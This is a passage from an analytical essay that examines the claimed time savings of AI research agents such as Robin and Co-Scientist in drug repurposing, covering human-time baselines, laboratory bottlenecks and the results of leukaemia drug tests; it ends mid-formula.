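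The two estimates could be consistent, because an expert writing a short article about one gene would leave most of the relevant papers unread, whereas the estimate for Robin is for someone who reads all of them. But the choice between these assumptions makes a fourteenfold difference to the speed-up, and it is far from obvious that a scientist looking for a drug would come closer to reading all the papers than to leaving most of them unread.

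The comparison also depends on how we count time when many copies of a program run at once, as WikiCrow shows. Each article took about eight minutes and fifty copies ran at once, so they did about 2,080 hours of work in about 42 hours of elapsed time. Compared with 60,000 human hours, WikiCrow was about 29 times faster if we count every copy's time, and about 1,440 times faster if we count only elapsed time. Robin's half hour is probably elapsed time too, because its literature agents also run in parallel. Elapsed time is a reasonable measure, since it's what a user notices, but it should be compared with the elapsed time for a human team, not the total hours of one person.

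FutureHouse converted its estimate of 60,000 hours into 6.8 "working years", which assumes that an expert works 24 hours a day, every day. At 2,000 hours a year, the job would take thirty years. The error suggests that these calculations were done quickly, and they probably shouldn't carry much weight. It makes the human look faster, so it is little evidence that FutureHouse was exaggerating.

### The whole cycle and the 200-fold figure

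The Nature paper, as quoted in *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug*, estimates that the thinking in a whole discovery cycle would take humans 872 to 937 hours, compared with less than two hours for Robin. If that total includes the 540 hours of reading, reading accounts for about 60% of it, leaving 332 to 397 hours for choosing, planning and analysing. Replacing the 540 hours with the 68 from the example above would lower the total to 400 to 465 hours.

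The top of the range is only 7% above the bottom. Two specialists could easily differ by a factor of two in how long they spent on the same project, so the range is too narrow to cover the real uncertainty about how long people would take. Perhaps it covers two ways of doing one part of the calculation.

The machine time also depends on which tasks are counted. People had to write Finch's instructions and turn Robin's outlines into protocols, and it is unclear whether the two hours include any of that work. If they don't, and the work took four hours in one cycle, the total would be six hours and the speed-up would drop from more than 436 times to about 150 times.

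The 200-fold figure fits neither comparison. It would be right only if Robin had spent 2.7 hours on the papers, or between 4.4 and 4.7 hours on the whole cycle. Neither the 2025 preprint nor FutureHouse's announcement contains the figure, and its basis remains unknown. It could describe a reduction from 400 hours to two or from 100 hours to half an hour, so it isn't a usable measure of the time Robin saved.

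### Who is the person in the comparison?

The 540-hour estimate applies to someone who starts with no knowledge of the disease. A specialist in retinal cells would already have read many of the 551 papers and would know roughly what the others were likely to add. That earlier reading took time, but the specialist can use it for every project, so not all of that time should count toward this one. A laboratory that already employs such a specialist would therefore save much less time than a newcomer to the field.

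A team of five could also split the 540 hours of reading and finish in 2.7 weeks, not counting time to compare notes.

Human researchers also use software. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Kording, who doubted the preprint's claims of full automation, said that scientists all use tools such as Google Scholar already and that AI is moving into the same space. By 2025, scientists could also ask an ordinary chatbot questions. A fair comparison for Robin is a specialist with these tools, who would take less time than someone reading every paper in full.

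FutureHouse could fairly easily have measured how long people took to do the data analysis, which is one part of the human baseline. Ghareeb and colleagues had a scientist check Finch's results by analysing the same flow cytometry data. The scientist followed much the same steps, with one extra correction for background light. People also repeated the RNA analysis. Their start and finish times would have given a measured human time, but the preprint reports only their results.

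### Would people have made the connection at all?

FutureHouse has a good reply to all this, which is that the hours a person would need matter little if, in practice, nobody would have had the idea. According to The Scientist, the team said that it knew of no other group that had proposed drugs that block rho kinase for dry AMD, and that it would have been very difficult to come up with the idea without its agents.

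The preprint's own references show that other researchers had come close. By 2015, a rho kinase inhibitor had been tested in a model of wet AMD, the form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow. A 2021 paper reported that blocking rho kinase helps retinal cells swallow debris again when they lack a receptor they normally need to do so. Researchers also knew that this process is impaired in people with AMD. A specialist could have put these facts together in an afternoon. If FutureHouse is right that nobody did so in the following four years, that supports its reply and also shows that reading speed wasn't the main obstacle.

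Ghareeb and colleagues make a more general argument using four drugs whose new uses came years after the key facts were published. The table shows the delays and the evidence the preprint cites for them.

| Drug | New use | Delay | Earlier evidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | Depression | 22 years | A monograph on the abuse of PCP, a related drug | A study of depressed patients from 2000 |
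| KarXT | Schizophrenia | 13 years | A chemistry paper from 1992 | The maker's annual report for 2019 |
| Dabrafenib | Hearing loss | 10 years | Work on the drug's action up to 2010 | A study in mice from 2020 |
| Leucovorin | Autism | 5 years | A 2008 paper on autism and folate in the brain | A 2013 paper on the same subject |

Dabrafenib is the most convincing of the four. The preprint also cites a 2008 paper that found that a signal called ERK promotes the death of hair cells in the ear. BRAF, the protein that dabrafenib blocks, helps switch ERK on. By about 2010, anyone who knew both facts could have suggested that dabrafenib might protect hearing, without the screening that eventually showed it.

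Even so, the ten years include much more than thinking time. They end with a result in mice, so they cover the screening and the animal work, and for most of the period probably nobody was considering the question. The reasoning itself takes a few minutes once somebody has both papers.

The ketamine delay ends with a study of patients, so it includes the time researchers spent designing the study, funding it and recruiting people after they had the idea. Robin would have shortened only the time before the idea. It isn't clear what the 13 years for KarXT measure, because the two documents cited are 27 years apart.

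Leucovorin fits the argument least well. Sequeira and Quadros co-wrote both the 2008 paper and the 2013 one. They can hardly have overlooked their own work, so something other than unread literature must account for much of the five years between the papers. Further experiments and the time needed to study patients seem more likely explanations.

The four delays average 12.5 years. Comparing that with Robin's two hours would give a speed-up of nearly 55,000 times, but this is meaningless because nobody spent 12.5 years working on any of these ideas. During those years, the right person either didn't look, or looked and couldn't get the work done. A fast system can help with the first problem because it makes looking quick. FutureHouse ran Robin on ten more diseases after dry AMD, and few laboratories would ask a specialist to spend weeks on each of ten diseases just in case. This is a good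 reason to expect more discoveries from systems like Robin, but it doesn't provide a human time for calculating a speed-up.

Researchers could test the reply directly by giving Robin only the literature up to 2010, asking it about hearing loss, and checking whether dabrafenib came near the top of its list. They would also need to limit the language model to what people knew in 2010, which is harder because a later model's training data may include the answer. Ghareeb and colleagues report no such test.

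### The bacterial case

Co-Scientist's best-known result comes closer to that kind of test, because the scientists already had the answer but had not published it. The result concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages have a head, or capsid, that holds their DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail fits only some bacteria, so it largely determines which species a phage can infect.

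Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. These can make their own heads and travel in them from one bacterium to another, sometimes carrying genes for drug resistance. Penadés and his colleagues wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in very different species. They found that cf-PICIs use tails from various phages. With a different tail, the same head can deliver its DNA to a different species.

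The group asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs come to exist across bacterial species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had only "minimal background information" and took two days to produce its top-ranked hypothesis, which matched the group's finding.

Penadés's group had done its experiments before it asked Co-Scientist for a hypothesis, so the test saved no laboratory work. Some accounts reverse this order. The introduction to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), for example, describes the hypothesis as one that researchers have "since" demonstrated by experiment.

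In its years of research, the group had to establish that cf-PICIs occur in different species, which raised the puzzle. It then had to think of explanations, discard the wrong ones, and prove the right one in the laboratory. Co-Scientist was given the puzzle and only suggested explanations. A fair comparison would need the time from when the puzzle was clear to when somebody in the group first thought of borrowed tails. Gottweis and colleagues don't say when that was.

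The speedup depends heavily on the missing date. Co-Scientist was about 900 times faster if the idea took five years to arrive, but only seven times faster if somebody suggested it two weeks after the puzzle became clear and the group then spent years proving it. In the second case, the faster step would hardly have affected the total time. The truth may well be somewhere in between, because groups often reach the right idea through experiments that rule out others. An early hint could then have saved both thinking and some laboratory work.

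The group also knew which answer was right when it read Co-Scientist's list. A laboratory without that knowledge would have needed experiments to choose between five plausible explanations, though the ranking would have helped here because the right one came first. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés and colleagues, Cell, 2025) assesses all five and reports that some of them opened new lines of research in the group's laboratories, which is a benefit but also means more work.

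### How much did the question give away?

Co-Scientist could not have copied the answer, which was unpublished, but it searches the open literature and could have found most of the facts behind it there. Elemento's observation that the successful hypotheses largely recombine published facts may apply here too. The question also contained a hint in the term "capsid-forming", which means that these elements make their own heads. A head of this kind needs a tail to get its DNA into a cell, so anyone who knows how phages work would wonder where the tails come from.

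Co-Scientist also had some help from being asked the right question. By the time Penadés asked it how cf-PICIs spread across species, his group had spent years learning that the puzzle was worth solving and had a definite answer. A scientist starting a project doesn't know either of those things.

The researchers argue that none of this told the system the answer. Gottweis and colleagues stress how little background it received, and knowing that a tail must come from somewhere is still a step away from proposing that different phages supply it and that this is how cf-PICIs reach new species. Penadés's group also gave the problem to other language models for comparison. This is a useful check because if several models solve a problem easily, the question probably revealed much of the answer. But it can't show how long a person would have needed with the same question.

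The group could have tested this fairly easily by giving a few microbiologists from other laboratories the same question and background, and two days each. If none of them had thought of borrowed tails, the two-day figure would be much more impressive. If most of them had, the comparison with years of research would look mistaken. The answer has now been published, so the test would need a new problem.

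Gottweis and colleagues at Google also ran a broader test, in which they asked Co-Scientist to rediscover a hypothesis from each of 200 papers published after the model's training data ended. They filtered the search results so that the system could not look up the answer. On an automatic quality scale from 1 to 10, the best hypotheses averaged 4.7 before Co-Scientist refined them and 5.6 afterwards. This suggests that the system often rediscovers a hypothesis only in part, and that the match on cf-PICIs was one of its better results. The test can't be used to compare speed, because nobody knows how long the scientists behind those papers took to think of their hypotheses.

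### Comparisons that count people's hours

Gottweis and colleagues report that, for Co-Scientist's leukaemia work, an expert clinician needed less than an hour to write the initial prompt, which asked for new drug combinations. Reviewing the results and choosing candidates for the laboratory took roughly three hours. The liver fibrosis and bacterial projects took experts a similar amount of time.

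The estimate of human time rests only on a remark by the scientists who took part, who noted that Co-Scientist does work which would otherwise take them "days and even weeks". If that means two working days, or 16 hours, then using Co-Scientist for four hours makes a scientist four times as fast. If it means two working weeks, or 80 hours, the scientist is 20 times as fast.

These numbers are rough, and they come from people who worked on the project, some of whom co-wrote the paper. But they measure how many hours of scientists' time the system frees, which a laboratory would care about. They exclude the computer's running time, which is sensible if the scientists can do something else while it runs. The gap between 20 for Co-Scientist and 1,080 for Robin probably comes more from the method of counting than from any difference between the systems.

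Researchers have made similar claims about newer systems. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScientist, an open-source system that searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyses data. Experts in the relevant fields evaluated it on five biomedical case studies. In one, OpenScientist built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood, and the model also worked on patients whose data the researchers had withheld. The analyses took minutes, and the researchers say people take months.

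The hidden patients are a good test of whether the model predicts survival, but they don't test the estimate of human time. "Months" could mean very different amounts of work. Suppose OpenScientist finishes an analysis in half an hour and a human analyst would take ten weeks. If the analyst worked on it full time, that would be 400 hours of work, and OpenScientist would be 800 times faster. The speed-up would fall to 160 times if the analyst spent only one day a week on the project, or 80 hours in total. Academics often have several projects at once, so the second case may be more typical.

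*AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*, a July 2026 BioWorld article by Moran, describes both the quality and speed of Biomni, an AI research assistant from Stanford University. It reports that Biomni's developers were responding to a decline in productivity, with discovery getting slower and more expensive even as data and papers multiply. "Less time" is a weaker claim than a ratio and easier to defend. Supporting it properly would require timing experts on the same tasks and having someone compare the results without knowing which were Biomni's.

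There still seems to be no timed comparison with people for drug repurposing. Google's team came close when it ranked experts' best guesses for 15 research goals against Co-Scientist's hypotheses. That comparison lacked only the experts' times, and a best guess might have taken ten minutes or a week.

The team then let Co-Scientist refine the experts' guesses. By the system's own ratings, the refined guesses at first improved about as fast as the hypotheses it had produced alone, and later overtook them. Gottweis and colleagues call this result preliminary, but it suggests that comparing a person with a machine may be the wrong experiment. Most laboratories will be choosing between a scientist who uses Co-Scientist and one who uses ordinary tools. A fair trial would have both scientists work on the same disease and count all the hours each spends until independent experts judge their lists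 of drugs equally good.

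## Which steps stayed slow, and can machines speed them up?

Researchers still have to test a computer's drug suggestions on living cells, which take days to grow and respond. FutureHouse's tests for dry AMD used cells that needed more than a week of preparation, and Google's tests for AML exposed cells to the drugs for three to four days. These steps would have taken just as long if people had chosen the drugs. Robots can save time on tasks such as moving liquids and running instruments at night, but they can't make the cells grow faster.

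### Robin's cell test, step by step

Ghareeb and colleagues used ARPE-19 cells, a laboratory line that came from the layer of cells behind a human retina. They put about 10,000 cells into each well of a plastic plate and let them multiply until they covered the bottom. They then left the cells alone for another week, by which time the cells had formed a cobblestone pattern and begun to make pigment, as they do in the eye.

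| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Cells multiply until they cover the well | Not stated |
| The layer of cells matures | 7 days |
| Cells sit with the drug | 1 hour |
| Cells swallow fluorescent beads | 3 hours |
| Researchers loosen the cells from the plate | 10 minutes |
| The flow cytometer measures each well | Not stated |

The cells spent about forty times as long maturing as they did with the drug and the beads. A robot would have had almost nothing to do during the week they matured, because the team didn't change the liquid they were growing in. The final measurement was already partly automated, since the flow cytometer had an attachment that drew samples from the plate.

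The researchers could have shortened the growing period a little by starting with more cells. If the cells double once a day and must multiply eightfold to cover the well, they need three days, and starting with twice as many saves one day. The cells would still need a week to mature, though. Skipping that week would give a faster result, but from cells less like those in the eye.

Testing more drugs adds very little time, because the cells in all the wells on a plate mature together. The cells in the first screen needed a week whether it covered five candidates or ten. The preprint's list of materials suggests ten, because its 21 compounds would fit ten candidates in each screen if one candidate was a pair of drugs.

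### Three experiments and at least two waits

Robin's search took three laboratory experiments. The first was a drug screen, in which Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. The second was RNA sequencing of a new batch of cells treated with Y-27632, and the third was a screen of ten more drugs, including ripasudil.

Each experiment needed its own cells. If all three batches matured for seven days, one after another, the maturing alone took 21 days. But Robin drew up its new list from the first screen, according to Rodriques and colleagues, so the second screen didn't have to wait for the RNA results. Running the last two experiments side by side would have cut the maturing time to 14 days. FutureHouse gives no dates for the individual experiments, so the real figure could be 14 days, 21 days or longer.

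RNA sequencing is also slow, usually taking a few days, or longer if several groups share one sequencer. The researchers had to break open the cells, extract the RNA, isolate the part that carries instructions for making proteins, convert it into a form the sequencer could read, check its quality and sequence it.

A laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by starting to grow cells early. This is difficult before the first screen, because nobody knows which cells to grow until Robin has picked an assay. The next round usually uses the same assay, so mature cells can be ready when Robin's new list arrives. This requires scheduling rather than a robot, and the main drawback is that plates go to waste when the plan changes.

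Even this one drug would need more rounds. Ghareeb and colleagues write that a definitive comparison of ripasudil and Y-27632 would require different doses and longer exposure. Researchers can test several doses on the same plate, but each extra hour of exposure makes the test an hour longer.

### Why the leukaemia cells needed days with the drugs

In the AML tests, most of the known waiting time came after the researchers added the drugs. Gottweis and colleagues exposed the cells to drug combinations for 72 to 96 hours and repeated the tests three times independently.

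A cancer drug may kill cells or slow their division, and either effect can take days to become clear. Suppose untreated cells double every 24 hours and a drug stretches this to 36 hours. After t hours, the number of treated cells as a share of the untreated ones is:

share = 2^(t/36) / 2^(t/24)

| Hours with the drug | Growth without the drug | Growth with the drug | Treated cells as a share of untreated |
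|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.12 times | 1.08 times | 96% |
| 24 | 2 times | 1.59 times | 79% |
| 72 | 8 times | 4 times | 50% |
| 96 | 16 times | 6.35 times | 40% |

After four hours, wells treated with the drug hold only 4% fewer cells than untreated wells, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between wells. After 72 hours, they hold half as many. A more precise instrument could detect the effect somewhat earlier, but an early reading would still miss a drug that starts to kill cells on the third day.

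Robin's bead test could be much shorter because it measured something cells do within hours. The length of a test depends on the biological question, so the difference between four hours and four days has nothing to do with which AI system proposed the drugs.

The repeats guard against problems such as an unhealthy batch of cells or an error in mixing the drugs. Three repeats run one after another would take nine to twelve days of exposure. If the researchers started them a day apart, the last would finish after five or six days. They could also start all three on the same day with the same batch of cells, but an unhealthy batch could then spoil every repeat.

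### The work left to people

People also had a lot to do between the waits. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that work with laboratory equipment, points out that for AML, experts guided the project and chose which experiments to prioritize, and the software carried out none of them. The roughly four hours that experts spent on prompts and on reviewing candidates do not include this laboratory work.

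FutureHouse's preprint describes the human jobs in more detail. The researchers chose which of Robin's candidates to test, then turned its outline of the experiment into a usable lab protocol. That included setting a dose for every drug, which they took from published work, using the highest one where papers disagreed. The doses ranged from 100 nanomolar for rapamycin to 16 millimolar for resveratrol, which is 160,000 times higher, so a single dose for all the drugs would not have worked.

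The researchers also had to get the compounds, which came from nine commercial suppliers and, in one case, as a gift from another company. A laboratory that keeps a large collection of drugs can start the same day, while one that orders them has to wait for the slowest delivery.

The team probably saved time by switching from retinal fragments to beads, which are easier to get but less like what these cells swallow in the eye. This kind of decision is hard to leave to software that has no record of what the laboratory has in stock.

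Two of the remaining jobs were purely computational. For the RNA experiment, a person wrote and ran a script that matched the sequences from twelve samples to the human genome and counted how many belonged to each gene. The other job was writing Finch's instructions. A current coding agent could probably do the matching and counting without help, and a laboratory can reuse a good set of instructions in later rounds. I expect both jobs to take much less time soon, but the cells would still take just as long to mature.

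None of these jobs should take weeks, but each has to wait until a particular person is free. If Robin finishes its list in an hour on Friday evening and the specialist who chooses the candidates reads it on Tuesday, the step takes four days.

### From first idea to publication

FutureHouse went from idea to submission in two and a half months, or about 76 days. Maturing three batches of cells would take 21 days in total, more than a quarter of that time. By the Nature paper's estimate, Robin took less than two hours to do the thinking in one discovery cycle, or about 0.1% of the 76 days.

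Seventy-six days is fast for a project that included building the software, and a small team would have struggled to do the reading by hand in that time. But it isn't typical for drug repurposing. A later user of Robin wouldn't have to build it, but might choose a disease whose cells take longer to prepare.

FutureHouse announced the results on 20 May 2025, almost exactly a year before the Nature paper came out. In between, the team added primary human retinal cells to the study, which come from donated tissue rather than a long-established laboratory line. These cells are scarcer than ARPE-19 cells and usually take longer to mature.

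Co-Scientist took slightly longer to reach the journal. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) announced the system on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*. The preprint followed the same month, and the Nature paper came fifteen months after the announcement.

Neither team has said how much of this time went on new experiments and how much on peer review, revision and editing, so it shouldn't all be counted as laboratory time. Publication also delayed other scientists less than these dates suggest, because they could read both preprints in early 2025 and start their own tests. They had to wait only for the later evidence and peer review.

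### Connecting Co-Scientist to a furnace

The version of Co-Scientist in the Nature paper only made proposals. In August 2026, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues described an extended version that can also work with laboratory equipment (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). They connected it to a semi-automated furnace for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a very thin solid layer on a surface.

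In one experiment, Co-Scientist wrote recipes for growing single-molecule-thick layers of three semiconductors. It adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and all three materials grew at the first attempt. Developing such recipes had previously taken days, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which was summarising a report in The Decoder.

Getting the recipe right the first time matters more than writing it quickly, because every failed attempt uses another furnace run. However, the fast method produced smaller and less uniform crystals than an optimised recipe, so a laboratory that needs the better crystals would still have to do some of the slow work. Schmidgall also said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

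In a second materials experiment, the team wanted a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material that normally requires a hazardous etching step. Co-Scientist needed 25 rounds of human feedback. The resulting material had a layered structure similar to an MXene's, but further experiments have to confirm how its atoms are arranged. The three semiconductors may have been much easier because they are well studied and have many published recipes.

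People still loaded the samples into the furnace by hand. Even so, materials science stands to gain more from fast planning than cell biology, because a furnace run can be short. Suppose a scientist spends three days planning a recipe and the furnace then runs for an hour. Cutting the planning to five minutes reduces the total from 73 hours to 65 minutes, a 67-fold speed-up. If the three days of planning come before ten days of growing and maturing cells, the same cut gives only a 1.3-fold speed-up.

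The August paper therefore shows that Co-Scientist can now help with some experiments, but it doesn't show that the AML tests would have gone faster, because none of the paper's laboratory work involved testing drugs on human cells.

### What robots save in biology

The most relevant evidence from biology comes from laboratories where robots handle the liquids. Google is developing one. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, have laboratory robots test them and use the results to design the next batch. The agents found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

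*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, explains how the robots avoid some expensive mistakes. The software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks that the arm won't hit anything or suck up air instead of liquid. If a result leads the agent to change the plan, the software has to check the equipment and samples again.

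In a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found better candidates, but control tests showed that they weren't really recognising the protein. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. The example is encouraging, but it also shows why a fast laboratory still needs controls and repeats. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robots.

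Commercial laboratories work on a larger scale. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, using plates with 1,536 wells each. At Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds laboratory robots, scientists can request an experiment in ordinary language and may have data by the next morning.

Testing every mixture of six doses of one drug and six doses of another takes 36 wells, or 108 if each mixture is tested three times, before adding any controls. Pipetting these by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. A robot can do it for twenty drug pairs while the scientist does something else.

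Automation would shorten a single round of Robin's test only slightly, though. The cells need 172 hours to mature, take up the drug and swallow the beads, not counting the time to cover the wells. If people spend another six hours handling them, the total is 178 hours. A robot that eliminated those six hours would save all of the working time but shorten the round by only about 3%.

### Nights and queues

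Robots can also work while people sleep. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run physics measurements for up to six days, or 144 hours. If the equipment could run only when someone was there, eight hours a day, the same work would take eighteen days. The agent would then finish three times as fast, even though each measurement took as long as before.

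Cells already grow at night, so a robot that can work around the clock saves less time here. It mainly helps by starting the next step sooner. If a layer of cells matures on a Saturday, a robot can start the test immediately, whereas most people would wait until Monday.

Automated laboratories can still need people. The A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, runs overnight, but when a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and may have to fix the problem remotely. Scientific American reports that the laboratory works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure applies to mixing, baking and scanning powders, and the same speedup shouldn't be expected with cells that need a week to mature. The A-Lab's researchers also had to correct a 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether its materials were new, and that kind of checking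 still takes human time.

Robots may save the most elapsed time by shortening queues. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and expects this to get worse as AI produces more hypotheses. For example, a facility that can test ten drugs a week can keep up with ten requests a week. If AI raised that to thirty requests, the backlog would grow by twenty drugs every week. After ten weeks, 200 drugs would be waiting, and a new request would have to wait twenty weeks. Faster planning would have made the facility's users slower overall. Using robots to triple the facility's capacity would prevent this backlog.

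Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds outside scientists to test its agents' ideas. This should help the groups that get access, but automated laboratories are expensive. Scientific American puts the price of one Ginkgo system at a US national laboratory at $47 million.

### Why a busy laboratory can still be slow

It's easy to read 2.2 million experiments a week as a sign that each one is quick. But the number of experiments a laboratory finishes each week (its throughput) is separate from the time each one takes. In a laboratory that runs steadily, the two are connected by a simple rule:

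experiments in progress = experiments started per week × weeks each one takes

If every experiment took one week, Recursion would need 2.2 million wells, or about 1,430 plates, in progress at its full rate. If every experiment took two weeks, it could keep the same weekly output by running twice as many plates at once, but each result would arrive a week later.

Testing many drugs at once helps when the tests are independent. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the one before, as Robin's second screen did. A laboratory could test all thirty of Robin's first candidates at once instead of choosing five or ten, but it would still have to wait for the results before choosing the next thirty.

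Robots also work best when the procedure stays the same. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Building Labs* that existing automated laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting one to a new experiment takes extensive manual engineering. Robin chooses a new assay for each disease, so a laboratory might spend longer adapting its robots than doing the experiment by hand, unless it repeats the experiment many times.

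Bai and colleagues built a system that designs and sets up its own laboratory, including the layout and the robots' skills. They tested it by making quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), so they have not yet shown that it can look after living cells. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, similarly finds that automated laboratories have so far worked only within limited setups. It also describes a 2025 study in which AI models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably good at laboratory work in that field.

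### Ways around the wait

Google DeepMind writes that automation "cannot rush nature's clock". This seems right for a given test on a given kind of cell, but a laboratory can sometimes choose a different test. In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo connected an AI agent to Ginkgo's robots and ran more than 36,000 reactions to find a cheaper way of making proteins. The reactions used the protein-making machinery of cells without the cells themselves, so no round had to wait for cells to grow. The agent cut production costs by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

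Drug researchers can do something similar when they only want to know whether a drug binds to a protein, but not for Robin's question, because only a whole cell can swallow a bead.

Another option is to predict the result and skip the experiment. In the August 2026 study, Co-Scientist predicted the patterns that engineered bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical. TechFeed reports that the predictions matched unpublished laboratory results on three of four features. But Co-Scientist was filling gaps between conditions that people had already tested, and the researchers acknowledge that it couldn't yet make such predictions for an entirely new system. For now, this approach could reduce how many doses a laboratory has to test, but it probably couldn't replace the first test of a new drug.

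The planning software may save the most time by reducing the number of rounds. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which sells AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. He has an interest in saying this, but simple arithmetic supports a modest version of his point. If each round takes ten days and planning it takes two hours, avoiding one round saves 120 times as much time as making the planning for one round instantaneous.

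Planning more slowly can therefore save time overall. If a laboratory let Co-Scientist run for two extra days before a ten-day experiment, the delay would save time on average if it had more than a one-in-five chance of making another round unnecessary. Whether longer planning improves the odds that much depends on how often the systems' proposals hold up in the laboratory.

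## Were the fast answers good?

Some of the drugs that Co-Scientist and Robin proposed worked on cells in the laboratory, and a few worked well. But the tests were small, and specialists already had some reason to try most of the successful drugs.

A poor shortlist slows the search because the laboratory spends its rounds testing drugs that fail. Suppose a laboratory tests five drugs in each ten-day round. If each drug has a 10% chance of working, a round has a 41% chance of producing at least one hit, and the laboratory needs about 24 days on average to find one. If each drug has a 40% chance, the average falls to about 11 days, so a team that took a week longer to draw up the better list would still finish sooner on average.

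### The first five leukaemia drugs

Oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's main AML list. Gottweis and colleagues report that three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the viability of AML cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

The researchers measured viability by adding a chemical that living cells turn into a coloured dye. A faint colour can mean that a drug killed the cells or only stopped them from multiplying, so "reduced viability" is a slightly weaker claim than "killed".

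The team summarised each drug's strength as an IC50, the concentration that reduces viability by half. They tested eight concentrations of each drug, usually three or four times apart, and fitted a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

share inhibited = C / (C + IC50)

C is the concentration of the drug. If the IC50 is 10 nanomolar (nM), the drug reduces the cells' viability by half at 10 nM and by 80% at 40 nM. A lower IC50 means a stronger drug. But a strong drug is only useful if it spares healthy cells, so the team also tested a line of non-leukaemic blood cells called TK6.

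Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 2 nM in three of the four AML cell lines and a much higher one in TK6. The fourth AML line, NOMO-1, did not respond. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that NOMO-1 cells can switch to other survival signals when binimetinib blocks the usual one.

Cerivastatin is a less practical find because its maker withdrew the cholesterol drug in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown. Pravastatin, another statin, failed, though the oncologists had picked both drugs because they thought statins might disrupt the metabolism of fast-growing cells.

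### Binimetinib's earlier trial

Doctors had already given binimetinib to AML patients. Gottweis and colleagues cite a phase II trial, published in 2019, in which the drug alone had limited efficacy. The patients had RAS mutations, which switch on the growth signal that binimetinib blocks. They had already had many treatments, but their leukaemia had returned or never responded.

The researchers reply that Co-Scientist proposed a different use. It suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients, without selecting them by mutation, because the drug might make their cancer more sensitive to ordinary chemotherapy. The distinction is reasonable, since a drug that fails in late disease can still help earlier. But the laboratory test measured binimetinib without chemotherapy, so its low IC50 is only weak evidence for this proposal.

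A later passage in the paper also weakens this reply. The team asked Co-Scientist which patients binimetinib would suit, and it chose frail, heavily pretreated ones because the body breaks down the drug by a route that avoids dangerous interactions with antifungal drugs, which AML patients often take. However, the trial had been disappointing in heavily pretreated patients.

Binimetinib should probably count as a hit in the cell test but not as a discovery. It also illustrates a wider problem with drawing shortlists from published work. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist lacks access to negative results, many of which are never published. It could therefore recommend a drug that several laboratories have already tried without success, and a faster search would not prevent the wasted round of testing.

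### KIRA6 and the harder search

The search limited to drugs without earlier preclinical evidence in AML is a better test of Co-Scientist's ideas. Experts chose three drugs from that search, and only KIRA6 worked well. The table shows that its strength varied widely between cell lines. The last column gives the estimated effect of a 40 nM dose, based on the simple curve above.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 | Estimated inhibition at 40 nM |
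|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | AML | 10 nM | 80% |
| NOMO-1 | AML | 144 nM | 22% |
| TK6 | Non-AML control | 180 nM | 18% |
| HL-60 | AML | 870 nM | 4% |
| MOLM-13 | AML | 1,750 nM | 2% |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. This is promising because KG-1a cells resemble the stem-like leukaemia cells that often survive chemotherapy. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias rich in such cells.

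Of the other lines, NOMO-1 was barely more sensitive than the control, and HL-60 and MOLM-13 were considerably less sensitive. By the same curve, a dose that halved the viability of MOLM-13 cells would reduce the viability of control cells by about 91%. KIRA6 is therefore a lead for at most one kind of AML, and the evidence for that kind comes from a single cell line.

The two drugs that failed, leflunomide and nanvuranlat, had limited effect on MOLM-13 cells. KIRA6 also did poorly in MOLM-13, so a laboratory that used only this cell line might have dropped all three drugs. Testing leflunomide and nanvuranlat in KG-1a as well would have made the comparison fairer.

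### Seven drug combinations

Co-Scientist also suggested drug combinations for AML. A good guess could save the most laboratory time here, because 2,300 drugs form more than 2.6 million pairs, too many to test. The team tested five pairs and two triples for synergy, which means that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict.

For the pairs, the team calculated a combination index:

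CI = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂

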